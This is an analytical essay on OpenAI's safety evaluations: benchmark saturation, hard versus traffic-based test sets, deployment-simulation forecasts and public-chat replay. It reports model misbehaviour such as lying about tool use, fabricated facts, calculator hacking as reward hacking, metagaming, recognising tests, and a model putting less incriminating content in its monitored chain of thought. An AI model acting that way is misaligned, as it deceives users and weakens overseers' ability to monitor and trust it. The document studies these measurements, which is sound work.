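OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results on two safety test sets for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. The older set, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, consists of requests for things OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes. Recent models passed nearly all of it. OpenAI called the set "relatively saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show whether one model was safer than another, and planned to stop publishing the results. The newer set is called the Production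 Benchmarks.

OpenAI scores both sets with a metric called not_unsafe. A second language model checks the final answer in each conversation against the relevant policy, and the score is the share of answers that pass. The failure rate is one minus the score. Safe answers pass as well as refusals, so the score isn't a refusal rate. A model that refused everything would score 1.000, because not_unsafe doesn't penalize false refusals (refusals of harmless requests). Like most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, it also doesn't measure severity.

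Both sets cover several languages, but the Production Benchmarks have much longer conversations, with several exchanges before the response that is scored. For example, a user might spend six messages on the plot of a thriller and then ask for working details of the murder weapon, after the model has already agreed to help with the book.

### The same model on both sets

The category names in the two sets match only partly. The table shows ChatGPT agent's not_unsafe scores where a comparison is reasonable.

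| Category | Standard set | Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.926 (non-violent), 0.891 (threatening) |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.854 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.000 | 0.826 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| Personal data | 0.996 and 0.988 (two subcategories) | 0.932 |
| Self-harm | 1.000 | 0.908 (intent), 0.947 (instructions) |

The failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing rose from zero on the Standard set to more than one in six on the Production Benchmarks. The lowest Production Benchmarks score was 0.803, for threatening harassment, which has no separate row in the Standard results. With all categories weighted equally, the average failure rate was 0.2% on the Standard set and 10% on the Production Benchmarks.

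OpenAI designed the Production Benchmarks to be harder than the Standard set, so the gap was expected. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the longer conversations and how much from the difficult subject matter, since the two changed together. OpenAI also ran StrongReject, a test that inserts known jailbreaks into prompts from the Standard set. ChatGPT agent scored 0.987 on the StrongReject prompts about non-violent crime, far above its 0.826 for non-violent wrongdoing on the Production Benchmarks. This suggests that the choice of conversations matters more than hostile wording.

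OpenAI wanted the harder set, Production Benchmarks, to distinguish between models, and it did. ChatGPT agent and o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, performed equally well on the Standard set, so those scores would not have helped anyone decide which of the two to release. On Production Benchmarks, ChatGPT agent beat o3 in all eleven categories, and the average failure rate fell from 17.7% for o3 to 10% for ChatGPT agent.

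### From "representative" to "challenging"

In July 2025, OpenAI described the Production Benchmarks as a harder set "with conversations representative of production data". Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, uses the same description. "Harder" is difficult to reconcile with "representative", because a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations would consist mostly of harmless requests, and its harmful ones would be about as hard as harmful requests usually are. "Representative" may have meant only that the conversations looked like real ones. But a reader who took the word in its ordinary sense could have concluded that ChatGPT agent mishandled one in five threatening conversations in real use.

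In both cards, OpenAI noted that scores would be lower than on the Standard set. With GPT-5.1, it added a more useful warning: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." By March 2026, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, OpenAI was reporting the scores under the heading "Challenging Prompts" and describing the conversations as representative of "challenging examples from production data". It also explained that it had built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Williams and colleagues define Challenging Prompts more bluntly, as production prompts that had previously induced misbehaviour, and call the selection adversarial.

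The name and the description changed within eight months. It is less clear whether OpenAI also changed how it picked the prompts, because in the 2025 cards it said only that the set was more challenging. The later description is the one to rely on. The Production Benchmarks are a worst-case-weighted test built from traffic.

Choosing prompts by past failures can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 prompts unsafely. It will fail on about 100 of them in the first run. If evaluators build a test from those 100 and run the same model again, it will fail on about ten and score about 0.900. OpenAI avoids the worst of this by rerunning older models on the set instead of comparing a new model with the original failures. But the set still over-represents the older models' persistent weak spots and omits those that only a newer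 model has, so comparisons will tend to favor the newer model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges the effect for a set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier models. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra on these prompts because the attacks targeted models like them. As a partial check, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training.

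Prompts collected from traffic may not be the hardest available. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version on two difficult sets of questions about biological weapons. It failed on 4.3% of a heavily filtered sample of risky prompts resembling traffic, and on 7.9% of prompts from experienced testers with relevant doctorates. On the same two sets, o3 failed on 10.1% and 17.1%. The failure rate on the experts' prompts was about 1.8 times as high as on the other set for GPT-5, and 1.7 times as high for o3.

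### The same failures counted in traffic

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on its Challenging Prompts and on "Representative Prompts", a broad sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. The model answered the sampled conversations, and a grader labelled the answers. From these labels, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100. On the Challenging Prompts, the model scored 0.790 for harassment, or about one violation in five.

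Williams and colleagues later measured how often GPT-5.4 Thinking produced such failures in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, which excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, among other things. Their figures allow a comparison of the two failure rates for nine categories.

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 answers in traffic |
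|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

A team that ranked its problems by the middle column would work on violence before sexual content, although failures on sexual content were eight times as common in traffic. It would also see no problem with extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, although failures in both categories occurred in traffic. Williams and colleagues found that the hard set also poorly predicts changes from one model to the next.

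The two columns also have different denominators. The first divides failures by the number of difficult prompts in one category, and the second divides them by all answers, most of which don't involve harmful content. Neither gives the probability that the model will mishandle an ordinary request for, say, hateful material. Calculating that would require knowing how many such requests users send.

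The multiplication that Yu and colleagues proposed gives poor estimates of how often failures occur when it combines the hard-set failure rate with a public estimate of prevalence. With WildChat's prevalences, it predicts about 400 sexual-content failures per 100,000 messages for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where Williams and colleagues measured 110. For hate, it predicts about 8, where they measured 39. Because one estimate is too high and the other too low, no single correction would fix both. Some of the mismatch must come from WildChat's unusual users and from categories that don't match, but a failure rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty is also the wrong input for the formula.

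OpenAI does use a fixed correction in one test, which checks whether a model's answers reflect harmful gender stereotypes when the user has a typically male or typically female name. The test uses prompts on which a small older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed a lot of bias, and OpenAI considers them ten times as difficult as normal traffic. It therefore divides the result by ten before publishing it, so the 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) corresponds to about 10% on the prompts themselves. This assumes that the prompts are exactly ten times as hard as ordinary ones for every later model, although OpenAI picked them for GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses. In the table above, the hard-set figure is about 60 times the traffic figure for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence.

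A hard test set can still give a roughly accurate estimate of how much a model has improved. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the fast version of GPT-5, it measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on both a hard test set and live traffic. On a fixed set of messages that resembled traffic and could provoke a bad response, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. In early tests with live users, the prevalence of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI called the live figures preliminary, and it had trained the model to avoid sycophancy on similar conversations. I would not expect the two measurements to match so well for a behaviour the model had not been trained to avoid.

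Emotional dependence and mental distress are harder to measure because, as OpenAI explained in August 2025, such conversations are important but appear to be rare. A random sample of traffic contains few of them, so OpenAI built new test sets that autumn. In an addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental-health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Without knowing how many conversations went wrong before, a reader can't tell whether the remaining 20–35% amounts to a handful of conversations a week or many thousands.

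### What a fall of a few points can mean

The table compares the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster version, on the Challenging Prompts with those of their predecessors. The figures for both models are from OpenAI.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.927 | 0.957 |
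| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | under hate | under hate |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.827 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Violence (later "gore") | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.845 | 0.810 |

Several of these scores fell by five points or more, but most of the drops are weaker evidence than they look. For the Instant models, OpenAI checked each change with an exact paired McNemar test. The test uses only the prompts on which one model passed and the other failed, and calculates how likely a split at least that lopsided would be if each result were a coin toss. If the new model failed all of those prompts, the p-value would be about 0.06 with five prompts and 0.03 with six, so it would take at least six to reach the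 usual 5% threshold.

By this test, only the falls in gore and sexual content were significant. The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.943, but not significantly, which means that GPT-5.5 Instant failed on at most five prompts. Assuming one answer per prompt, the only set size that fits this limit, the 0.943 and the 0.981 of an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Instant, is 53 prompts. GPT-5.2 Instant would then have failed on one prompt, GPT-5.5 Instant on three, and GPT-5.5, which scored 0.925, on four. A perfect score on 53 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5.5% on prompts of that kind, so the lower score may not reflect a real decline.

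The size of a drop in score doesn't reliably show whether it is statistically significant. Between the Instant models, the 5.1-point drop for sexual content was significant, but the larger 7.7-point drop for hate wasn't. The test sets probably differ in size, but OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes next to the scores.

Graders also make mistakes. GPT-5.5's hate score was 7.5 points below that of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Such translations do not violate OpenAI's policies, so the grader was wrong to penalize them. OpenAI left the score in the table with a footnote.

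A fall can also be real and matter little. When the fast version of GPT-5 scored significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexual exploitation, researchers at OpenAI read the answers and judged the violations to be of low severity. For the significant fall in sexual content, OpenAI points to a separate safeguard that is meant to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. The tests run on the model alone, without such safeguards, so they can overstate what users see. (That defence depends on how well the safeguard works, which these scores don't measure.)

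Live tests don't always agree with the benchmarks. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, despite the drop in offline scores, and it planned to investigate the disparity. It gave the same account for GPT-5.5 Instant. The offline drops may have been noise, or the difficult cases may be too rare for a live test to detect a change in them. The second explanation would be much more worrying, and a live test that samples ordinary traffic can't easily rule it out.

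Comparing scores across cards is riskier still. On non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.860 when OpenAI released it, 0.837 in the GPT-5.4 card (according to the figures that Williams and colleagues reproduce), and 0.990 in the GPT-5.5 card. The 15-point gap between the last two scores is twice the largest difference between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 in the table.

The re-scoring also erased most of an improvement that OpenAI had announced. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was significantly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on non-violent wrongdoing, scoring 1.000 against 0.923. In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.2 Thinking's score had risen to 0.993, leaving a lead of less than one percentage point. OpenAI re-runs the latest versions of its older models for each card and also changes its graders, so either could explain the rise. Williams and colleagues had to recompute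 GPT-5's scores because the graders had changed.

OpenAI now warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. The metric is now called "safe completion rate" and covers the model's actions as well as its words. Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation, and readers can use this comparison because both models' scores come from the same card. They cannot combine the cards into a trend from o3 to Astra, however, because the prompts, the graders and the older models' scores have all changed in between.

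The Astra card also has a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, a comparison that not_unsafe has never provided. Recent models have saturated other tests, as they did the Standard set. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads) for this reason, and Astra scores 99.99% on a newer test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions.

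## Forecasting failure rates by replaying past conversations

OpenAI could count GPT-5.4 Thinking's failures in traffic only once people were using the model, which is too late to inform the decision to release it. Williams and colleagues' method, deployment simulation, estimates such rates before release. It replays past user conversations, with an unreleased model writing the answers, and counts how often those answers go wrong. It is the most developed form of frequency-weighted evaluation, and Williams and colleagues checked its forecasts against what happened after release.

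A simulation also measures prevalence and failure rate on the same conversations, so it avoids the mismatch between requests that weakens calibrated frequencies. If one sampled conversation in 1,000 asks for hateful material and the model complies with a tenth of those requests, graders will count about 10 failures per 100,000 answers without needing to know either rate separately.

### From old conversations to a forecast

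The procedure has five steps:

1. Williams and colleagues draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
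4. The team adds any new kind to its list, freezes a grading prompt for each item, and runs the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic. It checks whether the audit missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the numbers were.

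Suppose someone exchanges four messages with GPT-5.2 about a tax return and then asks for the total. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 receives the whole conversation, including GPT-5.2's replies, and writes only the next answer. The method can't capture how users would adapt to the new model over a longer conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several exchanges and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

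The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with some kinds of traffic excluded. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The data allowed forecasts for three releases, two of them made in hindsight.

The graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking and tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content, such as hate or encouraging an unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the output of a tool. For these, the graders also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because deception often shows only there.

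The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the strictest test. Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the real rates on April 21. The real rates therefore could not have influenced the new forecasts, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

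### Measuring the error

For most comparisons, error is the ratio between the forecast and the real rate, with the larger number on top. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so Williams and colleagues add half a failure to every count and one answer to every sample size.

They chose a ratio because they care about errors that would change the expected number of incidents several times over. But the ratio treats forecasts that are too low and too high alike, and a developer should worry more about the low ones. Eight of the eleven content forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low.

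Their significance tests use a different score, the negative log-likelihood. If a forecast puts the failure rate at p, and the graders then find K failures in N real answers, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))

A higher score means the real count would have been more surprising if the forecast were right. Common failures affect the score more. For example, the forecast was off by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts (claims that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise) and by a factor of 21 for a much rarer failure. Relative to reusing GPT-5.2's rates, the error on fabricated facts still worsened the simulation's score by nearly twice as much as the error on the rarer failure.

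### Which way the rates moved

The simplest thing a developer can learn from a forecast is whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of conversations on which earlier models failed. The comparison covers three releases and the nine content categories that both methods measure.

| Correct directions | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
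|---|---|---|
| Rates that moved by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Rates that moved less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All rates | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All rates, GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The top row is the paper's headline result, usually given as 92% against 54%. It covers the large changes, which matter most. The simulation's only miss among them was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. Challenging Prompts also got this wrong. When Williams and colleagues included the misalignment categories, which Challenging Prompts don't cover, the simulation was right about 84% of the large changes.

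The simulation predicts whether a failure rate will rise or fall by comparing the simulated rates for the old and new models, so the predicted direction can be right even when both rates are too low. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, simulated harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4.

The gap between 92% and 54% overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts are for extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the set predicted no change. Williams and colleagues scored those predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The saturated test is a weakness, but OpenAI could fix it by adding harder extremism prompts.

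In a forum post about the paper, Williams and colleagues present the 92% as a finding of their GPT-5.4 study, although only four of the thirteen cases come from that release. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two right. Challenging Prompts did better on the five smaller changes, so the two methods tie over the whole release.

### How close the numbers were

The table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened, for nine of the 20 categories. Rates are per 100,000 answers.

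| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
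| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. Reading GPT-5.2's logs would not have revealed the increase.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports a median error of 1.5 times across all three releases. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because failure rates change slowly from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, and about 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would have the same failure rates as GPT-5.2. That assumption also has a median error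 of about 1.5 times, and its worst error is about 5 times, compared with 21 times for the simulation.

Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against both this no-change assumption and Challenging Prompts. To convert Challenging Prompts scores into rates, they fitted a line for each category through the scores and real rates of the three earlier models. They then calculated how often an average advantage at least as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each category's difference were random. Nine categories give 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of them produce an advantage at least that large, so p = 24/512 = 0.047.

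| Forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The final row differs from the second because Williams and colleagues corrected two mistakes. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates and had typed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made the simulation look better than it was. The researchers published all three versions, and they warn that the 0.047 is not confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

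The simulation never beat the no-change assumption at the 5% significance level. The Challenging Prompts estimates are also easy to beat. On the same nine categories, the no-change assumption beats them by about 95% as much as the simulation does. Forecasting from a line through three points is fragile. For non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

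Williams and colleagues reply that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change was bound to do well. The simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Some of that contrast is automatic, because the error of a no-change forecast is the size of the change and so is always larger in the first group. Nobody knows in advance which group a category will fall into.

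The better argument for the simulation is that a no-change forecast can never warn a developer that failures will become more common. Last month's logs are enough for a routine estimate of next month's failures. But a developer who wants to know whether the new model lies about its tools three times as often as the old one needs something like the simulation, and has to accept that it will sometimes be falsely reassuring.

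### Calculator hacking

The simulation's most falsely reassuring forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning that a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2.

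The miss is too large to be due to chance. In 200,000 conversations, the forecast rate would produce about three cases and the real rate about 70. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the cause, they split each forecasting error into two parts. They first ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic and compared the resulting failure rate with its real one. The model and the requests are the same in both, so any difference must come from the replay itself, such as a tool that behaves differently. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own prefixes with its replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes, to isolate the effect of using old conversations. The two effects multiply, so they can cancel out. If the replay halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will match the real rate despite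 both errors.

Flaws in the replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. They had expected the age of the conversations to matter more. If they are right, most of the worst errors came from fixable engineering problems, but the repaired version still has to produce better forecasts on a new release.

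The finding that old conversations do little damage to forecasts may not last either. The GPT-5 models resemble one another, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't cover a release that adds major new abilities. Even for a single model, rates drifted from week to week, and the typical drift was larger than the typical change between one model and the next. This suggests using only the latest conversations instead of months of them as they did, but OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

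Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the audit in step 3 can discover a new failure. When the audit was run in hindsight on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, so running it before release would have alerted OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues had calculated in advance that such a result would rule out new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming that the audit catches any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with that rate should occur 20 times, and would occur fewer than ten times with a probability of only about 0.5%. The assumption is weakly supported, because the audit has succeeded only once, with a fairly common behaviour.

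### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may behave better, or just differently, when it recognises a test, in which case its score no longer reflects its behaviour in use. OpenAI acknowledges that this has affected the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should reduce the problem because real people wrote the messages for their own reasons.

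Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all on GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each full transcript and judged whether it came from real use or from a test. A monitor searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test. Another looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the answer.

| Share of transcripts | Real traffic | Simulation | Traditional tests |
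|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often quizzing the model for fun or asking for help with schoolwork. It flagged real and simulated conversations as tests about equally often, so replaying a conversation doesn't seem to add cues that give it away as a test, at least in chats.

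The traditional tests, though, include AIME, a mathematics competition that a model would be expected to recognise as an exam. The pooled figures also depend on how many transcripts each test contributed. The 26.8% for alignment tests that probe for scheming comes mostly from one test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 44%. Most of the other tests had rates below 5%.

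The comparison also leaves out Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations. OpenAI notes that its tests built from traffic don't have the problem of evaluation awareness. That problem is therefore a reason to prefer replayed chats to invented scenarios, but it probably doesn't explain why the simulation forecast large changes better than Challenging Prompts did.

Press coverage simplified these results. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says that the model doesn't realise it is being tested. That goes further than the evidence, which is that a detector can't tell two sets of transcripts apart. The article also repeats the 92% and 54% figures without mentioning the no-change comparison, which the simulation did not win, and it quotes no outside critic.

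In the comments on the forum post, a reader asked what triggers evaluation awareness in replayed conversations, and whether those situations are also the ones that matter for safety. A reply named tool errors and other surprises, such as a file edited since the model last read it, and suggested that these explain why awareness was lower in simulation than in real use. If the same surprises also make a model more likely to misbehave, a low average rate of awareness is less reassuring, because the awareness would be concentrated in the riskiest conversations.

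### Replaying work that involves tools

Tool errors are a larger problem when the model works as an agent, for example by editing code over hundreds of steps. Its next action depends on files, network services and earlier results that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the damage that the forecast is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 continue them. The simulating model could see the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To check realism, they had GPT-5.4 compare a real and a simulated continuation and try to pick the real one. It chose the simulated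 one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself produced misbehaviour rates that roughly matched the real ones. Forecasts were also published for GPT-5.5, which misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but without a comparison to its real rates after release. Chance-level accuracy also shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference, and a more capable model might.

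OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and reported that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, notes that, according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning in these replayed tasks showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, against 2.8% for Sol. As reassurance, OpenAI reported that a Sol judge identified the real transcript only 57% of the time. According to the review, this shows only what Sol can notice, and OpenAI could have asked Astra to judge simulations of Sol's old traffic.

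The review's broader objection is that a low flag rate on everyday tasks doesn't show that a model is well aligned. That is right, and it applies to any frequency-weighted test, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that Astra will raise fewer flags in everyday use. The 9.6% matters more for that claim, though if flags were spread evenly over the tasks, perfect behaviour in a tenth of them would remove only about a tenth of the flags. Recognition could explain the halving only if the flags clustered in the tasks that Astra recognised, or if Astra recognised many more tasks than its reasoning shows.

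Both are plausible. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so graders that rely on the chain of thought will flag less, regardless of how the model behaves. OpenAI has since added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and monitoring.

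OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that models can recognize deployment simulations as tests, as they can with other evaluations, because inconsistent tool responses can give the simulation away. The effect on scores is hard to predict. In one study, OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave better when they think they are being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were somewhat useful for comparing models even though their rates didn't match those in real use.

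### Failures too rare to show up

A better replay would not help with very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have a little under a 10% chance of including it. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the audit needs ten examples to recognise a new behaviour, as Williams and colleagues assumed, reaching the standard they set for GPT-5.4 would take about 200 million conversations.

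Their proposed remedy is to sample more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct the estimate for the skew, but they did not try it in the paper. It also wouldn't help with failures that depend on something only the new model can do, because users had no reason to ask the old model for it.

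## Public chats compared with high-stakes test scenarios

Deployment simulation needs private logs, so in practice only the developer can run it. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the deployment simulation paper, tested in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) whether an outsider could do the same with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They also used WildChat to rank models from four laboratories, and the order was almost the same as in a ranking from Petri, a tool that puts models into invented high-stakes scenarios. The comparison is evidence on whether frequency-weighted and worst-case-weighted tests disagree about which models are safer.

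### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) write a new final reply to each. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 19 categories. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the failure rates with OpenAI's estimates of the real rates, which came from roughly 200,000 or more private conversations per model.

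They found that 95% of the forecasts fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 answers is therefore compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. Because the rates span four orders of magnitude, the forecasts can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they can't detect a doubling. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 when Williams and colleagues replayed OpenAI's own traffic for a slightly different set of models.

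Still, WildChat did better than one might expect of conversations that were two to three years old. It even reproduced calculator hacking at about GPT-5.1's real rate, although that behavior first appeared well after WildChat was collected.

Williams and colleagues report smaller errors for WildChat than Sheahan and Carroll do, because their paper covers only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Sheahan and Carroll's post also covers o3 and GPT-5. The mean error in the paper is a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent private traffic. For the misalignment categories alone, the mean WildChat error is a factor of 2.5 in the paper and 3.6 in the post. If both figures are plain averages, o3 and GPT-5 must have had a mean error of about 5.

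Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the mean error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled, presumably because a grader can't distinguish a guess stated as fact from any other statement without reading the reasoning behind it.

WildChat did much worse in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. They report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6, because the six make up most of the eight misalignment categories. If the six averaged even 37, the eight would average at least 28. Sheahan and Carroll call the errors "raw", which may mean that they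 left out the usual correction for tiny counts, in which case a few near-zero rates could produce enormous ratios. The 37 is therefore a poor guide to the typical error, but the gap is real, since a separate statistical score also showed significantly larger errors in these categories.

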